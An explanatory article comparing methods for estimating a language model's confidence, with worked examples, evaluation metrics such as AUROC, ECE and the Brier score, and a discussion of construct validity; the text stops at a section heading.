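# Is a Language Model's Internal Confidence One Construct or Several?

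## What is a language model's confidence, and how is it estimated?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Its answers to questions are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so people who use or study these models want an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, based on whatever information the model itself has about that. This is roughly what researchers mean by a model's confidence, which they usually express as a number between 0 and 1.

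Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so they use an *estimator*, which is any procedure that gives a number for how confident the model is in an answer. Some researchers train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Others look up the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer, or draw many answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. The simplest procedure is to ask the model how sure it is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, observe that studies often treat such estimators as interchangeable.

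Whether different confidence estimators measure the same thing matters for honesty evaluations, for example, which test whether a model asserts what it believes rather than whether its assertions are true. Such a test needs a measure of belief other than the assertion, and confidence estimators are the obvious candidates. If two estimators conflict, the result may depend on which one the evaluator chose.

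### Tokens, hidden states and sampling

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long, or whole words if they are common. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into *next-token probabilities*, which sum to 1. To produce an answer, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

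A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, for every token position. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) collects 29 hidden states for each question, one from each layer and one from before the first layer. Each contains 2,048 numbers and is taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

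*Sampling* means picking the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so that the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called *temperature*, written $\tau$ here, controls how random the choice is:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau=1$, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the most likely token's probability rises to 0.91 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.52 at a temperature of 2. The model is the same in all three cases, so a confidence estimate based on samples can depend on the temperature as well as the model.

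### The estimators, on one question

As a made-up example, suppose a researcher asks a language model "What is the capital of Australia?" and samples ten answers at temperature 1. Four are "Canberra", two are "It's Canberra", one is "Canberra, ACT", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". When the model's most likely token is chosen at every step, it answers "Canberra", and the researcher wants to estimate the model's confidence in that answer.

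**Token probability.** The most direct estimator multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, the *sequence probability* is

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. Say the model writes "Can" with probability 0.50, then "berra" with 0.96, then a token that ends the answer with 0.90. The product is 0.43. The wordier "It's Canberra" takes five tokens, and with probabilities of 0.25, 0.95, 0.85, 0.99 and 0.95 it comes to only 0.19, although it names the same city. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers score low even when the model has no doubt about any part of them. The usual repair is the *length-normalised* form, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

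$$P(y\mid x)^{1/N}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

This gives 0.76 for "Canberra" and 0.72 for "It's Canberra". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction amounts to assuming that longer answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the trouble with wording because each answer is a single letter. The estimator is the probability of the option letter, often rescaled so that the listed letters sum to 1. If the model gives 0.66 to the letter for Canberra and 0.30 to the three other letters together, the rescaled value is 0.66/0.96, or 0.69. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model must see the options before it chooses. They also found that replacing the last option with "none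 of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration in the models of that time. A letter's probability reflects how an option compares with the others listed, and a model can make that comparison well without being able to judge any option on its own.

The same paper introduced *P(True)*. Here the researcher shows the model the question together with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two replies. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the form

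$$\text{P(True)}=\frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True})+p(\text{False})}$$

If the model assigns 0.60 to "True" and 0.15 to "False" when asked whether Canberra is correct, Canberra's P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. P(True) is also a token probability, but for a different question from the one the model originally answered. Its value depends on the rest of the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues got better judgments on short-answer tasks when they also showed the model several of its own samples.

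**Sampling consistency.** Seven of the ten answers name Canberra, so the *majority share* is 0.70. In general, if $n_c$ of $M$ samples have the meaning $c$, the majority share is $\max_c n_c/M$. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the similarity of all pairs of samples. If two answers count as similar when they name the same city and as dissimilar otherwise, 22 of the 45 pairs in the example match, so the same samples score 0.49. Papers also differ in their sampling settings. Hobelsberger and colleagues mostly took five samples at temperature 0.7, while Matta and colleagues took sixteen at 0.5.

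*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, takes account of the whole spread of answers. It has three steps: sample, group the answers that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups,

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning $c$. The original version adds up the sequence probabilities within each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also describe a discrete version, which takes the groups' shares of the samples instead and can therefore do without token probabilities. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and natural logarithms, the example comes to 0.80. The minimum is 0, when all samples agree, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Had the researcher treated every wording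 as a separate answer, the entropy would have been 1.47, most of the increase being doubt about phrasing.

Two answers count as the same when each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model usually checks this. Kuhn and colleagues tested theirs against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it was right in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Some cases have no clear solution. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service where some samples gave the year and others the full date. Their method put these into separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. If a strict grouping separated "Canberra, ACT" from "Canberra", the majority share in the example would drop to 0.60 and the semantic entropy would rise to 1.09.

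Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. If all ten had said "Sydney", the majority share would have been 1 and the entropy 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim the method only at what they call confabulations, which are errors that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, and not at errors that a model makes every time.

**Hidden-state probes.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. The linear kind, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) defines it, is

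$$\hat c=\sigma\big(w^{\top}h_p^{(\ell)}+b\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$. Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Nobody can do this by hand with 2,048 numbers, but the arithmetic is easy to follow with two. If $h=(0.5,-1.2)$, $w=(1.0,-0.5)$ and $b=-0.2$, the sum is 0.9, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into 0.71.

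The formula does not specify the layer, the token position or the label, and researchers differ on all three. A common way to choose the layer is to train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on held-out questions, as *LUMOS* (2026) does. *LUMOS* reads the last token of the question and answer together, so its probe judges a particular answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) instead reads the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists, so its probe can only predict whether the model will get the task right.

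What a probe estimates depends on the label it is trained to predict. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses whether the model's first program passed its tests. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, P(IK) for "I know", on the share of thirty sampled answers that were right, and they adjusted the whole model during training instead of leaving it fixed. Ghosh and colleagues use whether the semantic entropy of ten samples is above the median for the model and task. Their probe therefore predicts disagreement among samples rather than correctness, and they warn against reading it as the point where the model "knows it is right". All of these are called internal confidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also makes explicit that finding a pattern in the hidden state with a classifier does not show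 that the model uses it.

**Stated confidence.** The last estimator is the confidence the model reports. A typical prompt, from Hobelsberger and colleagues, asks the model to answer and "provide your confidence (0–100)". If the model writes 90, its stated confidence is 0.90. Ghosh and colleagues use this format and two others. One offers five labels, from certain to no idea, which the researchers map to fixed probabilities. The other lets the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-2(1-p)$ points on average, so answering scores better than passing on average only if $p$ exceeds two thirds. This format shows only which side of that threshold the model's decision falls on.

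| Estimator | What the researcher needs | What it scores | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | token probabilities | one exact wording | 0.43 |
| Length-normalised probability | token probabilities | one exact wording | 0.76 |
| Option letter | token probabilities and a list of options | one option against the others | 0.69 |
| P(True) | token probabilities and a second prompt | one proposed answer | 0.80 |
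| Majority share | repeated samples | the commonest meaning | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy (discrete) | repeated samples | the question | 0.80 (higher means less agreement) |
| Linear probe | hidden states and labelled training data | the question or one answer | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | the model's text | one answer | 0.90 |

The values in the right-hand column are on different scales, so the differences between them do not show that the estimators contradict one another. A sequence probability of 0.43 may be high for a three-token answer, and semantic entropy is not a probability. Assessing whether the estimators agree requires many questions and measures that do not depend on scale.

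### How to compare and score estimators

*Rank correlation* asks whether two estimators put the same questions in the same order. Spearman's version, written $\rho$, ranks $n$ questions by each estimator, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of every question and, if there are no ties, computes

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If one estimator ranks five questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The calculation doesn't use whether the answers are correct, so two estimators can agree perfectly even if neither helps predict which answers are correct.

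The other measures compare an estimator's confidence with whether the answers are right. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC measures *discrimination*, which, like rank correlation, depends only on the order of the confidences. The probe for code reached 0.881 on held-out tasks. Prompt length alone reached 0.657 on those tasks, so an estimator can score well above 0.5 without picking up anything about the model.

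*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between the two,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers, of which a share $\bar y_b$ is right, with an average confidence of $\bar c_b$. For a sense of what bad looks like, Hobelsberger and colleagues had Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model from 2024, solve school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and its accuracy was 65.1%, for an ECE of 0.335. The AUROC was 0.548, barely above chance, so the model's statements failed on both counts. ECE also moves with the choice of bins. The probe of Ghosh and colleagues scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same data.

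The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts, showed how to split such a score into components:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\bar c_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

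Here $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy. The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise. Resolution is higher when an estimator separates answers that are mostly right from answers that are mostly wrong. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no estimator can change it.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and two estimators each assign a confidence to every answer. The first gives 0.70 every time. The second gives 0.95 on 60 questions, of which the model answers 54 correctly, and 0.30 on the other 40, of which it answers 16 correctly.

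| | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 or 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated because all its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70. But a user who sees 0.70 next to every answer can't tell which answers to check. The other estimator has a worse ECE but picks out 40 questions on which the model is wrong more often than right. Matta and colleagues make the same argument in general form. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulation with an estimator that uses the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. It gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so an estimator can score well on both measures without using the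 model's answer.

In real data, stated confidence can behave much like the constant estimator. Ghosh and colleagues compared three estimators on 842 questions, using Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with at most 7 billion parameters. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lowest ECE with fifteen bins, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement among samples. But its resolution was half as high (0.032 against 0.064), so its Brier score was worse. Selecting an estimator by ECE alone would therefore have meant choosing the less informative one. Stated confidence stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.50.

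### One quantity or several?

Much of the research has compared estimators to find which one detects errors best. Two comparisons from 2024 had different results. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, found trained hidden-state probes the most reliable, while Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better, with an average AUROC of 0.790 against 0.687 for a classifier on the final hidden state. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, later ranked 46 estimators on four datasets, using Llama 2 and Mistral models from 2023. For the same model, the rankings on different datasets were almost unrelated, so no single estimator was best overall, at least for these models.

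Comparing estimators by AUROC would not settle whether they measure the same thing, because two estimators can have the same AUROC and detect different errors. Hobelsberger and colleagues concluded from their comparison that each estimator captures a different facet of confidence, which raises the question of what the underlying construct is.

Matta and colleagues define confidence as the probability that a model with coherent beliefs would assign to an answer being right, and they leave open whether any actual model has such beliefs. How often a model produces an answer when sampled is a separate quantity. The two are equal only under an assumption that, in their view, researchers who use sampling usually make without stating it. Confidence as they define it is what psychologists call a *construct*, a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from several measurements.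 Psychologists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or anxiety, and they have developed tests to address it.

There are four possible answers to whether these numbers all estimate the same thing. The first is that there is one construct, which every estimator measures with more or less noise. An evaluator could then use whichever estimator takes the least compute, or average several. The second is that there are several related constructs, such as one for whether the model can handle a question at all and another for whether a particular answer is right. These would tend to rise and fall together but could still differ on any given question.

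The estimators may instead share a common component, with each also affected by something else, as sequence probability is by the length of the answer. Agreement between estimators would then be evidence about the model, but disagreement might reflect only the methods. There may also be no stable construct, because the estimates shift too much with the prompt, the temperature or the training label to be measuring anything constant. In that case, "the model's confidence" would have no meaning unless the method of measurement was specified.

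## Which estimators should agree by construction, and why do they still differ?

Token probability and sampling consistency both come from the model's next-token probabilities. Multiplying these along an answer gives the sequence probability, and drawing tokens from them gives the samples. Some agreement between the two estimators is therefore guaranteed, whatever the model is like inside.

### From token probabilities to sample shares

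Let $a$ be an answer in the sense of a meaning, such as "the capital is Canberra", and let $S_a$ be the set of all strings that express it. The model writes exactly one string per run, so the probabilities of these strings add up:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{y\in S_a}P(y\mid x)$$

In the Australian example, the sequence probability was 0.43 for "Canberra" and 0.19 for "It's Canberra". If "Canberra, ACT" and some rarer wordings add another 0.08 in total, the probability of the answer is 0.70.

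Nobody can list every string in $S_a$, but sampling estimates the sum. At temperature 1, each sample expresses $a$ with probability $p=P(a\mid x)$. The number of such samples out of $M$ therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the share $\hat p=n_a/M$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]=p,\qquad \text{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same variance for answers that follow written reasoning. For $p=0.7$ and ten samples, the standard error is 0.145. In about 15% of batches, five or fewer of the ten samples would name Canberra, and in another 15% nine or ten would. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 samples.

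The majority share is also biased slightly upward, because the researcher picks the answer after seeing the samples. If a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, the majority share in ten samples averages 0.62.

Semantic entropy errs in the other direction. Its two versions estimate the same quantity, one from sequence probabilities and the other from sample counts, but ten samples usually miss the rarer meanings. Suppose a model names Canberra with probability 0.70, Sydney with 0.20 and ten other cities with 0.01 each. The true entropy is 1.03, but a batch of seven Canberras, two Sydneys and one other city gives 0.80. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this on five open-weight models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using the probability-based version with 100 samples as the reference. The count-based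 version was too low on average at the usual sample sizes.

Because the two kinds of estimate share a target, researchers can also combine them. Zhou and colleagues add up the sequence probabilities of the distinct outputs sampled for each answer, and drop answers with very little total probability. On four mathematics datasets, this method matched the accuracy of majority voting with at most half the samples.

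A correlation between sequence probability and majority share is therefore weak evidence for an underlying confidence, because it would appear even if the model had none. No such identity links P(True) or stated confidence to the sample share. Both depend on what the model predicts after a different request, and a model could produce "Canberra" 70% of the time and still give "True" a probability of 0.2. If they do agree with the sample share, the agreement reflects something about the model, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

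### Wording and length

The sequence probability covers one string, while the sample share covers every string in $S_a$. Rank correlation would be unaffected if the two differed by the same factor on every question, but the factor varies because some answers have one natural wording and others have several. Suppose a model answers one question with a single string of probability 0.60, and another with three wordings of probability 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which total 0.90. The probability of the most likely string ranks the first question higher, 0.60 to 0.40, while the sample share ranks the second higher, 0.90 to 0.60.

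*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the problem for multiple-choice questions, where "PC" can take probability away from the listed option "computer". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the probability of all synonyms of an option minus that of the listed string. For Canberra this is 0.70 − 0.43, or 0.27. The same paper notes that the model's choice cannot change as long as the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The confidence in that choice can still fall substantially.

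Models often word the same answer differently. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that samples with the same meaning were worded differently on 59% to 67% of trivia questions, depending on the model.

Length has a similar effect, since longer answers get lower sequence probabilities. Length normalisation is meant to correct for this, but the normalised scores are no longer probabilities. The scores for "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" were 0.76 and 0.72, which add up to 1.48, so they need not match the share of samples that give each answer.

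The sample share depends in turn on which strings the researcher counts as $S_a$. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as an example of compatible answers that the usual grouping separates. If ten samples split evenly between the two phrases, the majority share is 0.5, even though no sample contradicts another.

### Temperature

The sample share estimates $P(a\mid x)$ only at temperature 1. For answers of one token, another temperature $\tau$ changes the probabilities to

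$$p_i^{(\tau)}=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them to sum to 1, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.845 (0.49/0.58) and 0.155. At a temperature of 0.7, which Hobelsberger and colleagues mostly used, the larger probability would become 0.77. Researchers normally read token probabilities at temperature 1, so comparing them with samples drawn at 0.5 means comparing two different distributions.

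When each question has only two possible answers, each with one wording, lowering the temperature keeps questions in the same order of confidence, but it creates more ties when confidence is estimated from samples. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, ten samples all agree 35% of the time at that temperature and 88% of the time at 0.5. Many questions then get a majority share of exactly 1, and the estimator can't rank them against each other.

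When an answer has several wordings, lowering the temperature can change which answer is most likely. Suppose the model replies "US", "USA" or "America" with probability 0.2 each and "Canada" with probability 0.4, all single tokens. At temperature 1, the United States has a total of 0.60. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before renormalizing, which gives 0.04 for each of the three US wordings and 0.16 for "Canada". The United States' share drops to 0.43, and Canada has the majority. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, raise this objection to methods that sharpen the distribution over whole outputs, because those methods sharpen each route to an answer separately. They sharpen the total for each answer instead.

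Some samplers also drop unlikely tokens. A common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a total of 0.9, the third token is dropped and rescaling raises the first to 0.78. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) includes the temperature in its notation for the probability of an answer, which seems right because that probability depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

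### Questions with several right answers

Wording and temperature make the two estimators disagree, but questions with several right answers make both of them low even when the model is correct. A model asked to name a desert animal might give four correct answers with probability 0.25 each. The sequence probability is then at most 0.25, the majority share is low and the semantic entropy is 1.39. P(True) could still be close to 1 for all four answers.

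*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version that asks for any one of several right answers, and a version too vague to answer. GPT-5 drafted the questions and human annotators checked them. The study applied 16 estimators to GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It scored each estimator by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 if the estimator ranks answers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks all right answers above all wrong ones.

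| Estimator | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Sequence probability and semantic entropy fell by almost the same amount on average, though on two of the models several estimators did slightly better when questions had more than one right answer. Stated confidence fell the most on average, but it held up in GPT-4.1 and fell sharply in Llama 3.3 70B.

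Vague questions had the opposite effect on the scores. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead kept to one reading, so token probabilities were high and samples agreed. Here too the two estimators could agree while both failed to detect that the question was vague.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this separates token probability from sampling consistency more sharply than wording does. Arzhantsev and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a sum over every possible piece of reasoning $z$:

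$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$$

A researcher who reads the probability of the final answer's tokens gets the last factor. Suppose a model solving an arithmetic problem has a 0.7 probability of taking a route that leads to 12 and a 0.3 probability of taking one that leads to 15. After either route, it writes the matching number with probability 0.99 and the other number with probability 0.01. The answer token then has a probability of 0.99 on nearly every run. But the probability of 12 over all runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, so about 70% of sampled answers will be 12.

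If a researcher kept one piece of reasoning fixed and sampled only the final answer ten times, nearly all the samples would agree, as the token probability suggests. So when sampled agreement and token probability differ, it is mainly because the reasoning is resampled for one and held fixed for the other. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) treats uncertainty about a question and uncertainty given a particular piece of reasoning as separate quantities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) treats the answer's probability summed over all possible reasoning as the right quantity for judging whether the final answer can be trusted.

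Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, with and without an instruction to reason first. On mathematical questions about images, reasoning lowered the PRR of sequence probability from 0.432 to 0.219 and raised that of the majority share from 0.345 to 0.684. But when the task was to recognise pet breeds, where reasoning does not improve accuracy, reasoning made both estimators worse.

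Welch and colleagues argue that the reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the final tokens mostly repeat it. To test this, they replaced every mention of the answer in the reasoning with a placeholder and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. On general-knowledge questions about images, the PRR of sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without any reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence for their explanation, though only in models that process images. The formula for sequence probability also applies to text-only models.

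### Probes and their labels

A hidden-state probe has no fixed relation to the output distribution, because what it estimates depends on the labels used to train it. The made-up cases below show the labels that three probes would receive for the same hidden states.

| What the model does | Label: the answer is correct | Label: semantic entropy is low | Label: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
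| Always answers "Canberra" and states 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Always answers "Sydney" and states 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Names a different desert animal each time and states 95% | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

If all three probes learned their labels perfectly, they would still disagree on the second and third rows, and none would be wrong. A label can also have little to do with the answer. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), for example, trains a probe to tell ambiguous medical questions from clear ones, and a high score is a reason to ask the user for more detail.

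Liang and colleagues distinguish *native* estimators, which measure uncertainty at the point in the model's computation where they read, from *surrogate* estimators, which read at one point to predict uncertainty at another. Ghosh and colleagues' probe is a surrogate for semantic entropy because it predicts from hidden states whether samples will disagree. If the probe agrees with semantic entropy on new questions, its training has worked, but this agreement shouldn't count as confirmation from a second, independent measure of confidence.

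Researchers need to take the same care with the labels they use for scoring. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines when a system should pass a question from a small model to a large one. It builds three labels from one set of answers: the small model is wrong, the large model is right, and both are true. Semantic entropy computed from the small model's samples detected that model's mistakes on school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.871. But those samples contain no direct information about the large model, so we can't expect the same scores to do as well on the other two labels.

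### How much information do the estimators share?

Estimators that read different parts of the computation might still pick up mostly the same information. Liang and colleagues approach this by placing four "lenses" in the order in which a model computes things:

1. The separate updates that each component of the model adds to the hidden state.
2. The hidden state, which is the sum of those updates.
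3. The token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state.
4. The probabilities of meanings, which come from grouping output strings.

Summing the components' outputs hides what each one contributed, converting the hidden state to token probabilities discards its overall scale, and grouping answers discards their wording. An estimator that uses only token probabilities can't distinguish two hidden states that produce the same probabilities. Anything computable from the token probabilities is in principle computable from the hidden state, though not necessarily easily. A single hidden state determines only the next token's probabilities, so obtaining a distribution over whole answers takes many further runs of the model.

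Liang and colleagues tested how much of the discarded information bears on correctness. They used three open-weight models, two versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. For every question, they took the model's most likely answer and 20 samples at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They then trained classifiers to predict whether the answer was correct. The first classifier received only features of the grouped samples, such as semantic entropy and the largest group's share. Later classifiers also received token probabilities, then the hidden state, then features of the components.

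| Information given to the classifier | Trivia, Qwen2.5 (instruction-tuned) | Trivia, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped samples | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.768 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.773 |
| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.774 |
| + component features | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.775 |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the three kinds of internal feature together added between 0.004 and 0.039 to the AUROC achieved with samples alone. Token probabilities added at most 0.013, about what one would expect if they and the samples reflect the same distribution. The hidden state helped most with errors that the model made at high token probability.

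The samples therefore already contained most of the information about correctness that these classifiers could find anywhere in the model. However, the features were added in a fixed order, so the results do not show how well a hidden state would predict correctness without the samples. The classifiers were also small, and a stronger one might extract more from the inner layers.

Liang and colleagues also compared each classifier with an established estimator that takes its input from the same point but isn't trained on correctness. None of these estimators outperformed its classifier. Semantic entropy captured most of the signal available in the grouped samples, while a simplified estimator based on attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions, fell furthest short of its classifier. An estimator that measures how much hidden states vary between samples dropped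 to chance on multiple-choice questions, where the samples were nearly identical. Two estimators can therefore disagree even when they have much the same information available, because each uses a different part of it.

*Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. It compares token-level entropy with a measure of how widely the hidden states spread out while the model writes its answer, and calls the two "near-orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. The evidence is a scatter plot for one model on one trivia dataset, with no correlation coefficient. The plot does show wrong answers with low token entropy and widely spread hidden states, so the signals are not identical.

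The gain from combining them was modest, though. Across 18 model-dataset pairings, the combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.676, against 0.655 for the average token log-probability. In nine of the pairings, one of the simpler estimators beat the combined score. Two normally distributed signals that each scored 0.655, and were independent within the right answers and within the wrong ones, would reach about 0.71 when combined. The shortfall could mean that the signals overlap more than the plot suggests, or that the hidden-state measure is a weak predictor of correctness.

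## What would show that several estimators measure one thing?

Two estimators can correlate because both reflect the model's confidence, or because both reflect something else, such as how familiar the topic is. The correlation alone doesn't show which. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what kind of evidence could distinguish these explanations.

### Construct validity

An employer can check a typing test by comparing its scores with how fast people type once they have the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered tests for which there is no adequate measure to compare against. Tests of a model's confidence have the same problem. Checking them against whether the model's answers are right doesn't solve it, because models are sometimes sure of wrong answers, and an estimator that flagged every such error would be measuring something other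 than the model's confidence.

They argued that to validate such a test, a researcher has to spell out a *nomological network*, the laws that link the construct to other constructs and to observable things. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, and ambition becomes a worse one if the scores are unrelated to social class and career aims.

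A network for a model's confidence could include the prediction that confidence rises when the prompt contains the answer, or that a model is more willing to bet on answers it is more confident in. If an estimator's value didn't change when a researcher put the answer in the prompt, that would be evidence against it measuring confidence, even if it detected errors well.

On this account, two procedures measure the same thing if the theoretical network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in the laboratory, although they measure the two in different ways, because one theory covers both. The theory of language models' confidence is much less developed, so researchers have to rely more on correlations. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that if two tests correlate less than expected, we can't tell from the correlation whether the problem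 is with the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct.

No single measure has to be the standard for the rest. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, and later trusted them over their sense of touch. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict semantic entropy, but if the two disagree about a question, the probe isn't necessarily wrong.

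### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

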